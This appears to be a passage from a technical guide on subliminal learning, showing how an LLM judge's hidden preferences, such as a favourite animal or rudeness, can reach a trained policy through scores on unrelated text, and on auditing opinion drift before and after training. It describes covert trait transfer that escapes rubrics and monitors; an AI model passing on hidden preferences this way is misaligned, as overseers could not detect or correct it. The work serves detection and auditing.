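In the experiments on opinions described so far, the rewards went to answers that took a side or deliberately stayed in the middle. A developer worried about opinion echo might remove every contested question from the training prompts and use the judge only on recipes, summaries and spelling, but this would fail if the judge's scores on recipes could carry its opinion on congestion charges. Nobody has tested this for opinions, but researchers have found that a simpler preference, such as a favourite animal, can reach the policy through scores on lists of numbers.

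Their work grew out of *subliminal learning*, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves cats. It then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The prompt is not in the student's training data, yet after training the student often names the cat as its favourite animal.

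Training on numbers can change what a model writes about animals because the network uses the same parameters for both. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts on the teacher much like a single vector added to its internal activations, and that this vector carries the trait to the student. The effect depends heavily on the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to its weights, and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. With 500,000 lists, they also produced the effect by training all the weights, although Nief and colleagues had concluded that it is an artefact of such add-ons.

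### A judge that chooses between lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, the teacher writes every number the student learns from. A judge writes nothing, so its preference has a much narrower route. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested that route with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one as student and one as judge. The student, with no prompt about animals, wrote five continuations of each list. The researchers computed how probable the judge found each continuation under two system prompts, one saying that it loved cats and one neutral, and scored the continuation by

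log P(continuation | cat prompt) − log P(continuation | neutral prompt).

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer. Each comparison therefore gave the student one bit of information from the judge.

Magistrali and colleagues trained one copy of the student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the lists labelled as preferred. Both copies then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite of five animals. For a second round, each copy wrote new lists, the judge labelled them, and training continued. The table gives the gap between the normal and swapped copies in preference for the judge's animal, apparently in percentage points.

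| Judge's animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The effect strengthened over successive rounds of fine-tuning, but with DPO the gap shrank for all three animals, contrary to the general claim in the paper's abstract. The effect was also weak for pandas. After one round of DPO, the normal copy favoured pandas more than the swapped copy did on 52% of the questions, about chance, compared with 96% for lions. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with.

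Most judges used in training print a verdict, but this one had only supplied probabilities, so the researchers also asked it which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences" and used its choice as the label. The normal copy then favoured the judge's animal more than the swapped copy did on 34% of the questions for pandas, 12% for lions and none for cats. Labels with no effect should give a figure near 50%, which makes these results hard to read as weaker transmission, the researchers' description. The swapped copy favoured cats more on every question, so the two copies did differ, but in the wrong direction. All 50 questions went to the same two trained models, so agreement across questions doesn't show whether repeating the training would give the same result.

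### Training on the judge's full score

Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral score, which removes everything the judge likes regardless of its favourite animal. Developers who train on an ordinary judge's scores don't do this. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the full score and used it as the reward in GRPO, so the student learned only from its own outputs and one number for each. In their experiments, what all the judges had in common accounted for 96 to 99.6% of the judges' effect, so the animal preference could only be passed on through the remainder.

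The students were a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. The researchers made each judge by giving a copy of the student's starting model a favourite animal, either through a system prompt or by fine-tuning it on 400 examples. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, and the reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list. A list that broke the format or named either animal under study received the lowest reward in its group of eight. Training ran for 80 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.04. Two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals make 48 combinations, which Kim and Choi call cells.

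### The paired-judge formula

Eighty steps of training can change a student's view of sloths for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. The student learns the list format, for example, and concentrates on its most typical outputs. Kim and Choi therefore used a paired-judge design, in which one student had a judge that loved sloths and the other a judge that loved lemurs. They measured each student's *preference margin* B, the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test sentences. The effect of the judge's preference is then

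S = ½ [(B_sloth,80 − B_sloth,0) − (B_lemur,80 − B_lemur,0)],

where the subscripts give the judge's animal and the training step. Anything that moves both students equally cancels out. Half the *sum* of the two changes gives that shared movement.

When Llama wrote numbers for prompted judges, the margin fell by 0.594 under the sloth judge and by 0.772 under the lemur judge, averaged over eight pairs of runs. Someone who compared only the sloth judge's student before and after training would conclude that a sloth-loving judge had turned it against sloths. The formula separates a shared fall of 0.683 from an effect of +0.089 towards the judge's animal. An opinion audit can use the same formula, replacing B with the log-odds of supporting a public policy.

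Kim and Choi dropped two cells because the starting student followed the list rules too rarely. They ran 8 to 28 pairs in each of the other 46. Seventeen cells show an effect at a 5% false-discovery rate, at which about one in twenty reported effects should be a false alarm, and an eighteenth narrowly misses that threshold. All 18 effects are in the direction of the judge's animal, and six come from lists that contain only numbers. Ten effects remain after a stricter correction that allows for cells sharing students and test sentences. Kim and Choi ran more than the basic eight pairs in 35 cells, and the average effect in the additional pairs alone was positive in 27 of those cells, so the finding does not rest on a few lucky runs.

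Hidden words explain little of this. In one cell, up to 18% of Qwen's early lists contained words such as "squishy" and "goo", which the slug-loving judge rewarded. The other 17 effects remain when that cell is excluded.

The effects are small. Kim and Choi give S = 0.035 as an example of the scale. At that value, the odds of one name over the other differ by about 7% between the two students. If one student were evenly split, the other would favour the judge's animal by 52 to 48.

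### Splitting the reward

To locate the effect within the reward, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on

r = c + α · s,

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between the student's own judge and the other one. With α = 1 this is the original reward. With α = 0 both students receive the same reward, and only the part common to the two judges remains.

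They tried this in two sloth–lemur cells with eight pairs each. Setting α to 0 changed S from +0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from +0.089 to +0.004 in the other, and neither new value differs reliably from zero. This mainly confirms that the comparison has no hidden fault, since two students with identical rewards should differ only by chance. The more informative result is that the students moved about as far from their starting model without s as with it. They also still followed the list rules. Nearly all the visible change in training came from c, so an auditor who watched only the size of that change would have seen nothing unusual when s was present. Doubling s did not reliably increase the effect.

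A further test replaced each group's eight scores with fixed numbers that kept only their order. The effect stayed about the same, so in these two cells the order alone was enough to pass on the preference.

### From the judge's scores to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the route into four stages, each of which can fail separately.

*Emission* means that the judge's favourite animal affects its scores on the lists. The test for emission was whether judges with different animals disagreed more than judges given the same animal in different wording or with a different random seed, and they did in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but this was unrelated to the real animals' sizes.

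*Absorption* means that the lists the judge favours are ones that also move this particular student towards the animal. For a list *y*, let *d*(*y*) be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores, and let *k*(*y*) measure how closely a rise in the list's probability goes with a rise in the student's preference margin. At the first update,

change in S ≈ η · Σ *d*(*y*) · *k*(*y*),

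where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the lists in that step. If the two quantities are unrelated, the judges can disagree strongly without any effect on the student's favourite animal. If they are negatively related, the student starts to move away from the judge's favourite.

*Transfer* accumulates over the 80 steps. The student's lists change as it learns, so the relation between *d* and *k* can appear, fade or reverse along the way. Between 96 and 98% of the variation in S for a given pair of animals came from the random seed, and Kim and Choi conclude that one pair of runs gives almost no information about a cell. This is another reason to be cautious about the results for single animals in Magistrali and colleagues' study.

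*Behaviour* refers to whether a shift in the preference margin carries over to an answer the student would give. The sloth–lemur cell described above had about three times the effect of a warbler–slug cell, but only the warbler–slug cell changed the student's sampled answers. In the sloth–lemur cell, the shift did not reach the capitalised word "Sloth", which would begin a direct answer. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells and found a change in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither change is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

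Measurements from the early stages can partly predict the effect before training begins. Across 35 cells, absorption averaged over several versions of each judge correlated at 0.49 with the eventual effect. Absorption was less useful for predicting which cells would pass the statistical threshold. A classifier based on it was right for 57% of cells, while predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 61%.

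### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits closer to character. They told one judge in its prompt that it loved being rude, and told the paired judge that it loved being polite. Two other pairs contrasted harsh with gentle and persuasive with neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. Testing all three pairs with both students and both kinds of text gave twelve conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs.

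At the last step, the student's preference margin had shifted towards the judge's trait in four cells and away from it in two. The researchers also calculated which of two self-descriptions the student would choose based on its probabilities. This *implied choice* shifted in five cells. The table gives the effect on the margin at the last step, in standard deviations across pairs of runs, and the shifts in implied choice at the points in training where they were statistically established. A minus sign means a shift away from the judge's trait.

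| Student and text | Judge's trait | Effect on the margin | Shift in implied choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, invented words | rude | +0.20 (not established) | +0.75 to +1.00 |
| Qwen, invented words | harsh | +0.95 | +0.31 to +0.66 |
| Qwen, numbers | rude | −0.57 | +0.47 to +0.66 |
| Qwen, numbers | persuasive | −0.41 | −0.81 to −0.62 |
| Llama, numbers | harsh | +0.10 (not established) | −0.75 |

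Kim and Choi call this a safety risk because the trait does not appear in any rubric or in any of the student's text. But the shifts never exceed one percentage point, and two of the five go against the judge. In the third row, the margin and the implied choice move in opposite directions. The test also concerned how the student describes its own manner, so it did not show that the student wrote ruder replies to users.

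### Judges built on other models

The effect was weaker when the judge was not a copy of the student. Kim and Choi gave the Llama student a judge built on the small Qwen model, and gave the Qwen student a judge built on Llama. The judge's favourite animal still affected its scores in 45 of 46 cells, but no cell showed an established effect on the student. The average S fell from 0.016 to 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005. They also tried judges with 8 billion parameters from both families in eight cells where the original judge had influenced the student. None of the 16 combinations produced an established effect, even when judge and student came from the same family.

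Absorption explains the difference, because the preference of a judge built on another model affects the scores of different lists, which have little connection with animals in the student's network. On the same lists, the score differences between two such judges correlated at most 0.12 with the score differences between judges built on the student's own model. Kim and Choi could still have missed a very small effect, particularly with the larger judges, which they tested on only eight pairs per cell.

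Developers sometimes use a judge built on the policy's own model, as in *DeepSeek-V4* and *Training AI Co-Scientists*. But those judges score answers against rubrics, whereas Kim and Choi's reward was the raw probability of the text. Rubric scores may reflect an unrelated preference much less, or in a different direction, as the written choices in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment did.

### A stronger penalty can increase the effect

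Feng and colleagues found that a student acquired a hidden preference more strongly when the KL coefficient was larger. The exponential formula predicts the opposite for a stance that the judge rewards directly. They took existing sets of preference comparisons and kept the pairs in which a prompt about loving owls most increased a model's relative preference for the chosen answer. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on those pairs with DPO. The student barely acquired the preference for owls at a coefficient of 0.02, and raising the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference.

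Their explanation is that a penalty favours simple changes to the network, and a general liking for owls may be a simpler change than memorising thousands of separate comparisons. They chose the learning rate that gave the strongest effect at each setting, so the result shows what can happen under favourable conditions, not what a typical run would do. Kim and Choi's results also suggest that a penalty gives limited protection, because one of their established effects came from a group of cells in which the policy's KL divergence from the starting model ended at only about 0.09.

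### Would an opinion travel this way?

Neither Magistrali and colleagues nor Kim and Choi tested a political opinion or a position on a public policy. The closest evidence comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which teachers with a favourable view of Ronald Reagan, among other subjects, answered ordinary instructions. The student learned from the teacher's text, not from a judge's scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites this work as evidence that subliminal learning can shift a student's sentiment towards political figures. The teacher's text had been filtered to remove references to the subject, but Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found people and language models could often still detect the preference in what remained.

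Some of Kim and Choi's other tests suggest that the effect would be weaker for opinions. In six cells they replaced "You love sloths" and similar prompts with "You hate sloths" or "You have read about sloths". The "love" prompts produced an effect in five cells. The "hate" prompts still moved the student *towards* the named animal in three, and the neutral prompts did so in two. Much of what the student picked up therefore came from the mention of the animal rather than the judge's attitude to it.

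Another set of prompts named both animals and swapped only the attitudes, such as "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the reverse. With these prompts, the preference influenced the judge's scores at most a fifth as much as before, and the effect on the two Llama students tested this way was borderline. Judges fine-tuned on matched comparisons still preferred the intended animal but did not reproduce the original effect. A supporter and an opponent of congestion charges both have congestion charges in mind, so two judges that differ only in that opinion would resemble these matched judges more than the original ones.

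The direct route also has a much larger effect where it exists. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, a stance gap of 0.0014 on answers about the charge would move the log-odds by 0.035 at the optimum, the size Kim and Choi use to illustrate their effects. A judge with that gap would pick the supporting memo in about 5,004 of 10,000 matched pairs. Removing contested questions from the judge's work should therefore remove most of the risk of opinion echo, even if scores on unrelated text slightly reflect the opinion.

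A direct test would train two copies of an assistant only on recipes, scored by judges whose prompts differ in one word, "support" or "oppose", and then ask both copies about the congestion charge. Kim and Choi's results suggest that the test would need dozens of pairs of runs, because the random seed could easily affect the answers in one pair more than the judge's opinion does.

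## Comparing a model's stances before and after training

A judge's stance gap predicts how training will change the policy's opinions. To check whether they changed, an auditor has to ask the policy the same questions before and after training. The method Bhatia and colleagues used to measure value drift is a good template, but an auditor has to add to it to find out whether the judge caused the change.

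### Saving the models and fixing the questions

The auditor first saves the starting model, so the comparison leaves out the effects of supervised fine-tuning. During training, the auditor saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Bhatia and colleagues saved one every 100 steps of PPO so they could see when a stance changed and whether it later changed back.

The auditor should choose the questions before seeing any trained model's answers. Bhatia and colleagues began with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. They had GPT-4o rephrase each one as a question, grouped the questions into 22 clusters by meaning, and kept 11 on which people clearly hold different values. After removing purely factual questions, they drew 50 at random from each cluster, for a total of 550.

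Anyone who picks questions after seeing the results will tend to pick ones where the model's answers changed by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two that shifted most clearly and reported only the results from those new questions.

The plan should also define which answers count as support. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each answer's stance towards a named topic, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration. This works less well for a topic such as racism. Training a model with DPO on answers opposing racism raised its measured support for racism by 0.18, while training it on answers supporting racism lowered measured support by 0.07. A plausible explanation is that the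 classifier counted support for anti-racist measures as support for racism. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a specific proposal as the topic, such as "the city should introduce the $5 charge".

### Sampling and scoring the answers

Bhatia and colleagues sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and at zero a model always picks the most probable next token. With one answer per question, an auditor cannot tell whether a model supports the charge 55% or 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help, because both models would probably support the charge every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends drawing several answers and advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

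For each answer, the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-4o gave to each of the three stance labels. They averaged these probabilities over the five answers to each question, then over the topic's 50 questions. This gave three numbers for each topic, such as 0.30 support, 0.60 neutral and 0.10 oppose.

They computed two measures from these numbers. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one of the three numbers between two checkpoints. *Drift time* is the fraction of training that passes before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If support peaks at 0.70, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.75, and first reaches 0.65 after 300 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.3. Drift time means little when the numbers have barely changed. In one run on the topic of religion, all three drift magnitudes rounded to zero, but the drift times were 0.79, 0.79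 and 0.11. Asking fewer questions also tends to shorten the drift time, because it widens the interval and the number reaches it sooner.

Before comparing two models, the auditor should compare the starting model with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test. Two independent sets of answers from one model should differ only by noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, noise can make two test scores for a single model differ by more than the published scores of two competing models.

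Kaplan also checks that the method detects changes of known size. For opinions, an auditor could fine-tune three copies of the starting model, each on a set of answers in which a different share (50%, 60% or 75%) supports the charge. If the audit cannot rank the three copies correctly, a finding of "no drift" for the trained policy is weak evidence that its opinions stayed the same.

If the model can reason before answering, the auditor should run the whole comparison both with reasoning on and with it off. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful answered test questions much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment did not test political opinions, but a shift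 in them could also go unnoticed if the auditor tested only with reasoning on.

### Why multiple-choice surveys mislead

Multiple-choice questions would take much less work to score, and many studies of political bias use them. Hagendorff accepts that models lean left but considers much of this research methodologically poor, especially studies that give models questionnaires. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly criticizes multiple-choice tests for covering only a narrow slice of everyday use and overlooking how bias can appear in realistic conversations.

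Forced-choice questions are particularly unsuitable for comparing a model's stances before and after training. If the only options are "agree" and "disagree", a model that used to discuss both sides and now recommends the charge may pick the same option both times. Its choice may also change when its advice does not, because training can affect how a model handles lettered lists. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier research in which stances depended heavily on how the prompt was written, including whether it forced a choice.

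Open-ended questions reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats prompt construction as a possible source of error and reports a model's lean separately for prompts built from templates and prompts written by a language model. Context also affects how strongly a model commits to a stance. *PoliticsBench* rates commitment from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance with a commitment to act). Eight models averaged 3.08 when asked directly for their views and 4.47 in role-play scenarios that pressed them to decide. An audit of advice on congestion charges should therefore include prompts like those a city official would send, with a deadline and a request for a recommendation, and use the same wording before and after training.

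### What paired political prompts add

A model can decline to recommend anything and still help one side more than the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for this that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. One might ask for a persuasive speech in favour of the congestion charge, and the other for a speech against it. A grading model then scores each pair of replies on three measures: whether they are equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refused.

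Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used these pairs in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to test a Llama model with 8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning it on answers written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The model was even-handed on 82.0% of the pairs before training and on 49.8% afterwards, averaged over five training runs. Because the training answers slanted both ways, the model's average political lean may hardly have changed, and a simple count of stances could have missed this drop.

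An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors, so the auditor should also record which side received the better reply. A drop from 82% to 50% could mean that the trained model now writes worse speeches for the charge, worse speeches against it, or some of each.

Paired prompts can also miss opinion echo. When a prompt asks for a speech against the charge, nearly all eight answers in a GRPO group oppose it. If the judge scores opposing answers 0.4 lower, nearly the whole group gets the same penalty, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. The judge's opinion can still affect how the policy answers such a prompt if the judge prefers opposing speeches that concede more to the other side. An auditor therefore needs the neutral questions to see which side the policy takes, and the paired prompts to see how well it argues for each side on request.

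Each question in OpenAI's test has five versions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, which help to separate echo from sycophancy. Emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. An average across the five versions could therefore show a lean that comes partly from unequal sycophancy, so the auditor should report results for the neutral version separately.

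### Separating opinion from refusal, hedging and length

Training can change how often a policy takes a side without changing which side it prefers. The table shows invented results for a starting model and two policies trained from it, with 100 answers from each.

| Model | Support | Oppose | No side | Support among answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |
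| Policy A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Policy B | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% |

Policy A's answers support the charge twice as often as the starting model's, but they also oppose it twice as often. A judge that gives low scores to evasive answers and favors neither side could produce this result. Policy B gained only six supporting answers, but its odds of support over opposition rose from 3:1 to 9:1. In the exponential formula, a stance gap changes exactly these odds, so Policy B is the more likely case of opinion echo. Policy A still matters to the city, which is now twice as likely to receive a recommendation to adopt the charge. The auditor should report both the share of answers that take a side and how those answers split between support and opposition. The split should be calculated separately for each question, because a policy that refuses less may start to take sides on different questions.

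The neutral label combines two kinds of answer. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral items from the WildChat data, 62% resembled refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A policy that replaces refusals with balanced discussion would show no drift under their coding, although its users would notice a large difference. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) drops refusals when averaging stance scores, which can also mislead. If a policy stops refusing mainly when it would support the charge, the average moves towards support even if all its other answers stay the same. A separate label for refusals makes these changes visible.

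Auditors need to score hedging separately from the side a model takes. "Adopt the charge" and "on balance, the charge may be worth trying" both count as support, but the second is a much weaker recommendation. The commitment scale from *PoliticsBench* lets an auditor record a loss of confidence without mistaking it for a change of side. Kaplan's coding counts hedged answers as misaligned, which suits a test with only one acceptable answer but not a contested question.

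Answer length can also distort the coding. Bhatia and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. If training teaches the policy to write longer answers with the recommendation at the end, the cutoff may remove the recommendation, and the classifier may label the answer neutral. The auditor should set a limit that the longest answers rarely reach. The auditor can also have the classifier label only the sentence that contains the recommendation. If the shift appears in full answers but not in those sentences, it probably comes from the surrounding text.

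### The classifier's own lean

Every number so far depends on a language model that reads the answers, and that model can also be biased. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter models classify tweets about abortion. Human labelers marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion, while one model marked 27.9% and the other two marked 43.9% each. All three overused the neutral label. None of Kotte's changes to the instructions corrected the problem.

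If a scorer adds five points to every answer, the bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison. Kaplan argues that a scorer's biases cancel this way as long as they stay the same, but a classifier that mislabels a fixed share of answers makes the change look smaller than it was. One of Kotte's models flagged 43.0% of another set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the share in the human labels. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors happened to cancel. If the true share of hateful tweets rose by 20 percentage points, a model with these error rates would show a rise of only about 9, because replacing a harmless tweet with a hateful one raises the chance of a flag only from 23.9% to 68.4%.

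Unequal errors can also make a balanced change look one-sided. Suppose that, in every 100 answers, training turns 60 neutral ones into 30 that support the charge and 30 that oppose it. A classifier that recognises 90% of supporting answers but only 60% of opposing ones, and labels the rest neutral, would show support rising by 27 points and opposition by 18. The auditor would see a nine-point tilt towards the charge, although the policy had moved equally in both directions.

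To find such errors, people have to label a sample of answers from both the starting model and the trained policy, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The auditor can then estimate separately how often the classifier recognises support, neutrality and opposition, and whether this changed with the policy's style. Two of the researchers in Bhatia and colleagues' study reviewed 100 answers alongside GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of the classifications. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 85 to 96%. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of cases. That makes an error peculiar to GPT-4o less likely, but the two models could still be biased in the same direction.

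The judges in *PoliticsBench* did share a political lean. The researchers chose three models that had scored at different points on the political spectrum in their first experiments, hoping to balance their leanings. But the judges' scores for the balanced answer averaged 15.5, on the left side of the scale, with a standard deviation of only 1.6, so averaging over the three judges could not remove the lean.

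Raters also agree more readily on where a model stands than on how far it has moved. Fu and colleagues had three models rate political answers and compared their rankings. For answers to neutral prompts, the rank correlation between any two raters was at least 0.91. For shifts after a user stated both an identity and an opinion, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. On 100 answers from this harder condition, the three models' average rating had a correlation of 0.63 with the average human rating, so it explained only about 40% of the variation in the human ratings. A constant lean in the models' ratings would not affect the correlation, which stays the same if three points are added to every model rating.

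The auditor's classifier must not be the judge that trained the policy. Training makes answers that this judge scores highly more common, including any it misreads. Suppose the judge scores support for the charge highly and misclassifies praise of faster buses as support. The policy learns to praise buses, and the same judge, used as the classifier, counts this as a rise in support that no human reader would find. A model from the same family may make the same mistake. *Templated or fully synthetic?* uses three classifiers from China, Europe and the United States, none from the developers of the models it tests. Harris and colleagues warn that their grader was closely related to the model that wrote their training answers, and interpret their results as showing only the direction of the effect.

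The choice of grader can also affect whether a pair of replies is judged even-handed. Anthropic found that two of its models agreed on even-handedness in 94% of cases, and that one of them agreed with GPT-5 in 92%, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a pattern in the disagreements with GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral but avoided the task, whereas Claude failed it. If training makes a model evasive towards one side, these two graders could disagree about whether anything has changed.

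The auditor should also classify all the answers in one batch, in random order, after training ends. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and an update to the classifier between two batches could look like a change in the policy.

### How small a shift the audit can detect

For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the share of supporting answers before training from the share after training. The average of these differences is the estimated shift. With *n* unrelated prompts and a standard deviation *s* in the differences, the smallest shift that the audit will detect 80% of the time is about

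2.8 · *s* / √*n*.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection (the test's *power*). If *s* is 0.35, a test with 550 prompts can detect shifts of about 0.04 (four percentage points) or more, while a test with the 50 prompts on a single topic can detect only shifts of about 0.14 or more.

Comparing the model's answers to the same prompts before and after training makes the test more sensitive. Some questions attract far more supporting answers than others, and subtracting each prompt's earlier share of supporting answers from its later share removes these differences. If the shares vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, an auditor who used a different set of 550 questions after training could detect only shifts of about 0.07 or more.

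Drawing more answers per prompt helps up to a point. When a policy's answers are evenly divided and the auditor draws five before training and five after, chance alone gives the differences a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the total standard deviation is 0.35, real differences in how far prompts moved have a standard deviation of only about 0.15. Drawing twenty answers per prompt would reduce the total to 0.22, and the auditor could then detect a shift of 0.09 with 50 prompts. Reliably detecting a shift below 0.06 would take more than 50 prompts, even with unlimited answers per prompt. A better classifier would probably reduce the noise less, since most of the noise in Kaplan's experiments came from the tested model and not from the scorer. It would still be useful, because adding prompts does not correct a classifier's bias.

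Because of these limits, a finding of "no change" doesn't rule out a real shift. Suppose support for the charge rises by 0.02 on 50 prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, so the policy may have moved towards the charge by as much as 0.12. An auditor who wants to rule out a shift of 0.05 should say so beforehand and collect enough prompts for the whole interval to fall between −0.05 and 0.05.

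### Related questions and multiple topics

The formula assumes that stances on different prompts change independently, but stances on different wordings of one question do not. Kaplan writes six versions of each question but treats the question as the unit, resampling whole questions with their six versions together to compute an interval. *evalci* describes a related problem with drawing several answers to one question. An analysis that ignores this grouping can make the standard error less than a third of its proper size.

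For example, suppose the 550 prompts consist of 110 questions in five wordings each, and the changes for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average change is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent prompts. The 550 prompts therefore carry as much information as 183 independent ones, and the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.04 to 0.07.

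Testing topics separately makes each test weaker. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 11 topics below 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% significance level by 11. With 50 prompts per topic, this raises the smallest detectable shift from 0.14 to 0.18. Testing only the overall average avoids this loss of sensitivity but may miss the effect. For example, if stances are scored by support for regulation, training on a judge that favours congestion charges and opposes rent control could raise the score on the first topic by 15 points and lower it on the second by 15, leaving the average unchanged. In Kaplan's preliminary test, the overall score did not change even though two of the seven kinds of behaviour did.

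The auditor also has to decide whether the conclusion covers only the 11 tested topics or contested topics in general. With the 550 prompts, the auditor can show that a policy moved by four points on average over the tested topics. Support for a claim about contested topics in general depends mainly on how much the shifts vary between topics. If their true standard deviation is 0.10, an auditor using 11 topics with 50 prompts each can detect a general shift only if it is about 0.10 or larger. Adding topics would help more than writing more prompts on the same ones.

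### Tracing the shift to the judge

After the auditor has established a shift, its cause is still unknown. Suppose the starting model supports the congestion charge in 40% of its answers. One copy trains under a judge told to favour the charge, and its support rises to 62%. Another copy trains on the same prompts under a judge whose instructions are identical except that they tell it to oppose the charge, and its support rises to 54%.

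The increases are 22 and 14 points. As in the paired-judge formula for hidden traits, half their sum is the shared change, 18 points, and half their difference is the change specific to the instructed opinion, 4 points. An auditor who had tested only the first copy might have attributed all 22 points to the judge's instructions. In log-odds, the scale used for the theory's predictions, the shared change is 0.73 and the specific change is 0.16.

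Questioning both copies on 550 prompts can measure these two copies precisely, but it doesn't show whether repeating the training would give the same result. If the random seed makes copies trained in the same way vary with a standard deviation of five points, half the difference between two copies has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a measured effect of 4 points could easily be chance. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time would take about nine pairs of runs, each with new seeds.

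The auditor should apply the formula to opposition as well as support, because support alone can hide the labels' effect. Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of a model on opposite answers about family values. Measured support rose by 0.21 in one copy and 0.18 in the other, a specific change of only 0.015. Opposition rose by 0.20 in the copy trained to oppose and did not change in the other, a specific change of 0.10. Both copies gave fewer neutral answers, but only the copy trained to oppose replaced many of them with opposing answers. The coding may also have contributed to the similar rises in support. The training answers defended either inclusive or traditional families, but the classifier apparently looked for support for "family and relationship values", which an answer praising traditional families might well express.

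### Opinions the two judges share

The shared 18 points may still include the judge's opinion, because instructions to oppose the charge don't necessarily reverse a preference that the underlying model already has. Suppose the matched memos show that both judges favour the charge, with a stance gap of 0.090 for the first and 0.057 for its supposed mirror image. If training runs to completion at τ = 0.1, the exponential formula predicts 62% for the first copy and 54% for the second, as in the example. The judges' opinions would then explain the whole shift, although the paired comparison attributes only 4 of the 22 points to the difference in instructions.

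To divide up the shared part, the auditor can train more copies of the starting model under other rewards. One copy is scored by a neutral judge, which uses the same model and rubric but has a measured stance gap near zero. Telling the judge to be neutral is not enough, because its underlying preference may remain. Another copy is trained on an opinion-free reward computed by a program, for example one that checks for correct arithmetic and the requested format. The table adds invented results for these two copies.

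| Reward | Pro-charge answers after training | Change from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge told to favour the charge | 62% | +22 |
| Judge told to oppose the charge | 54% | +14 |
| Neutral judge | 46% | +6 |
| Opinion-free reward | 43% | +3 |

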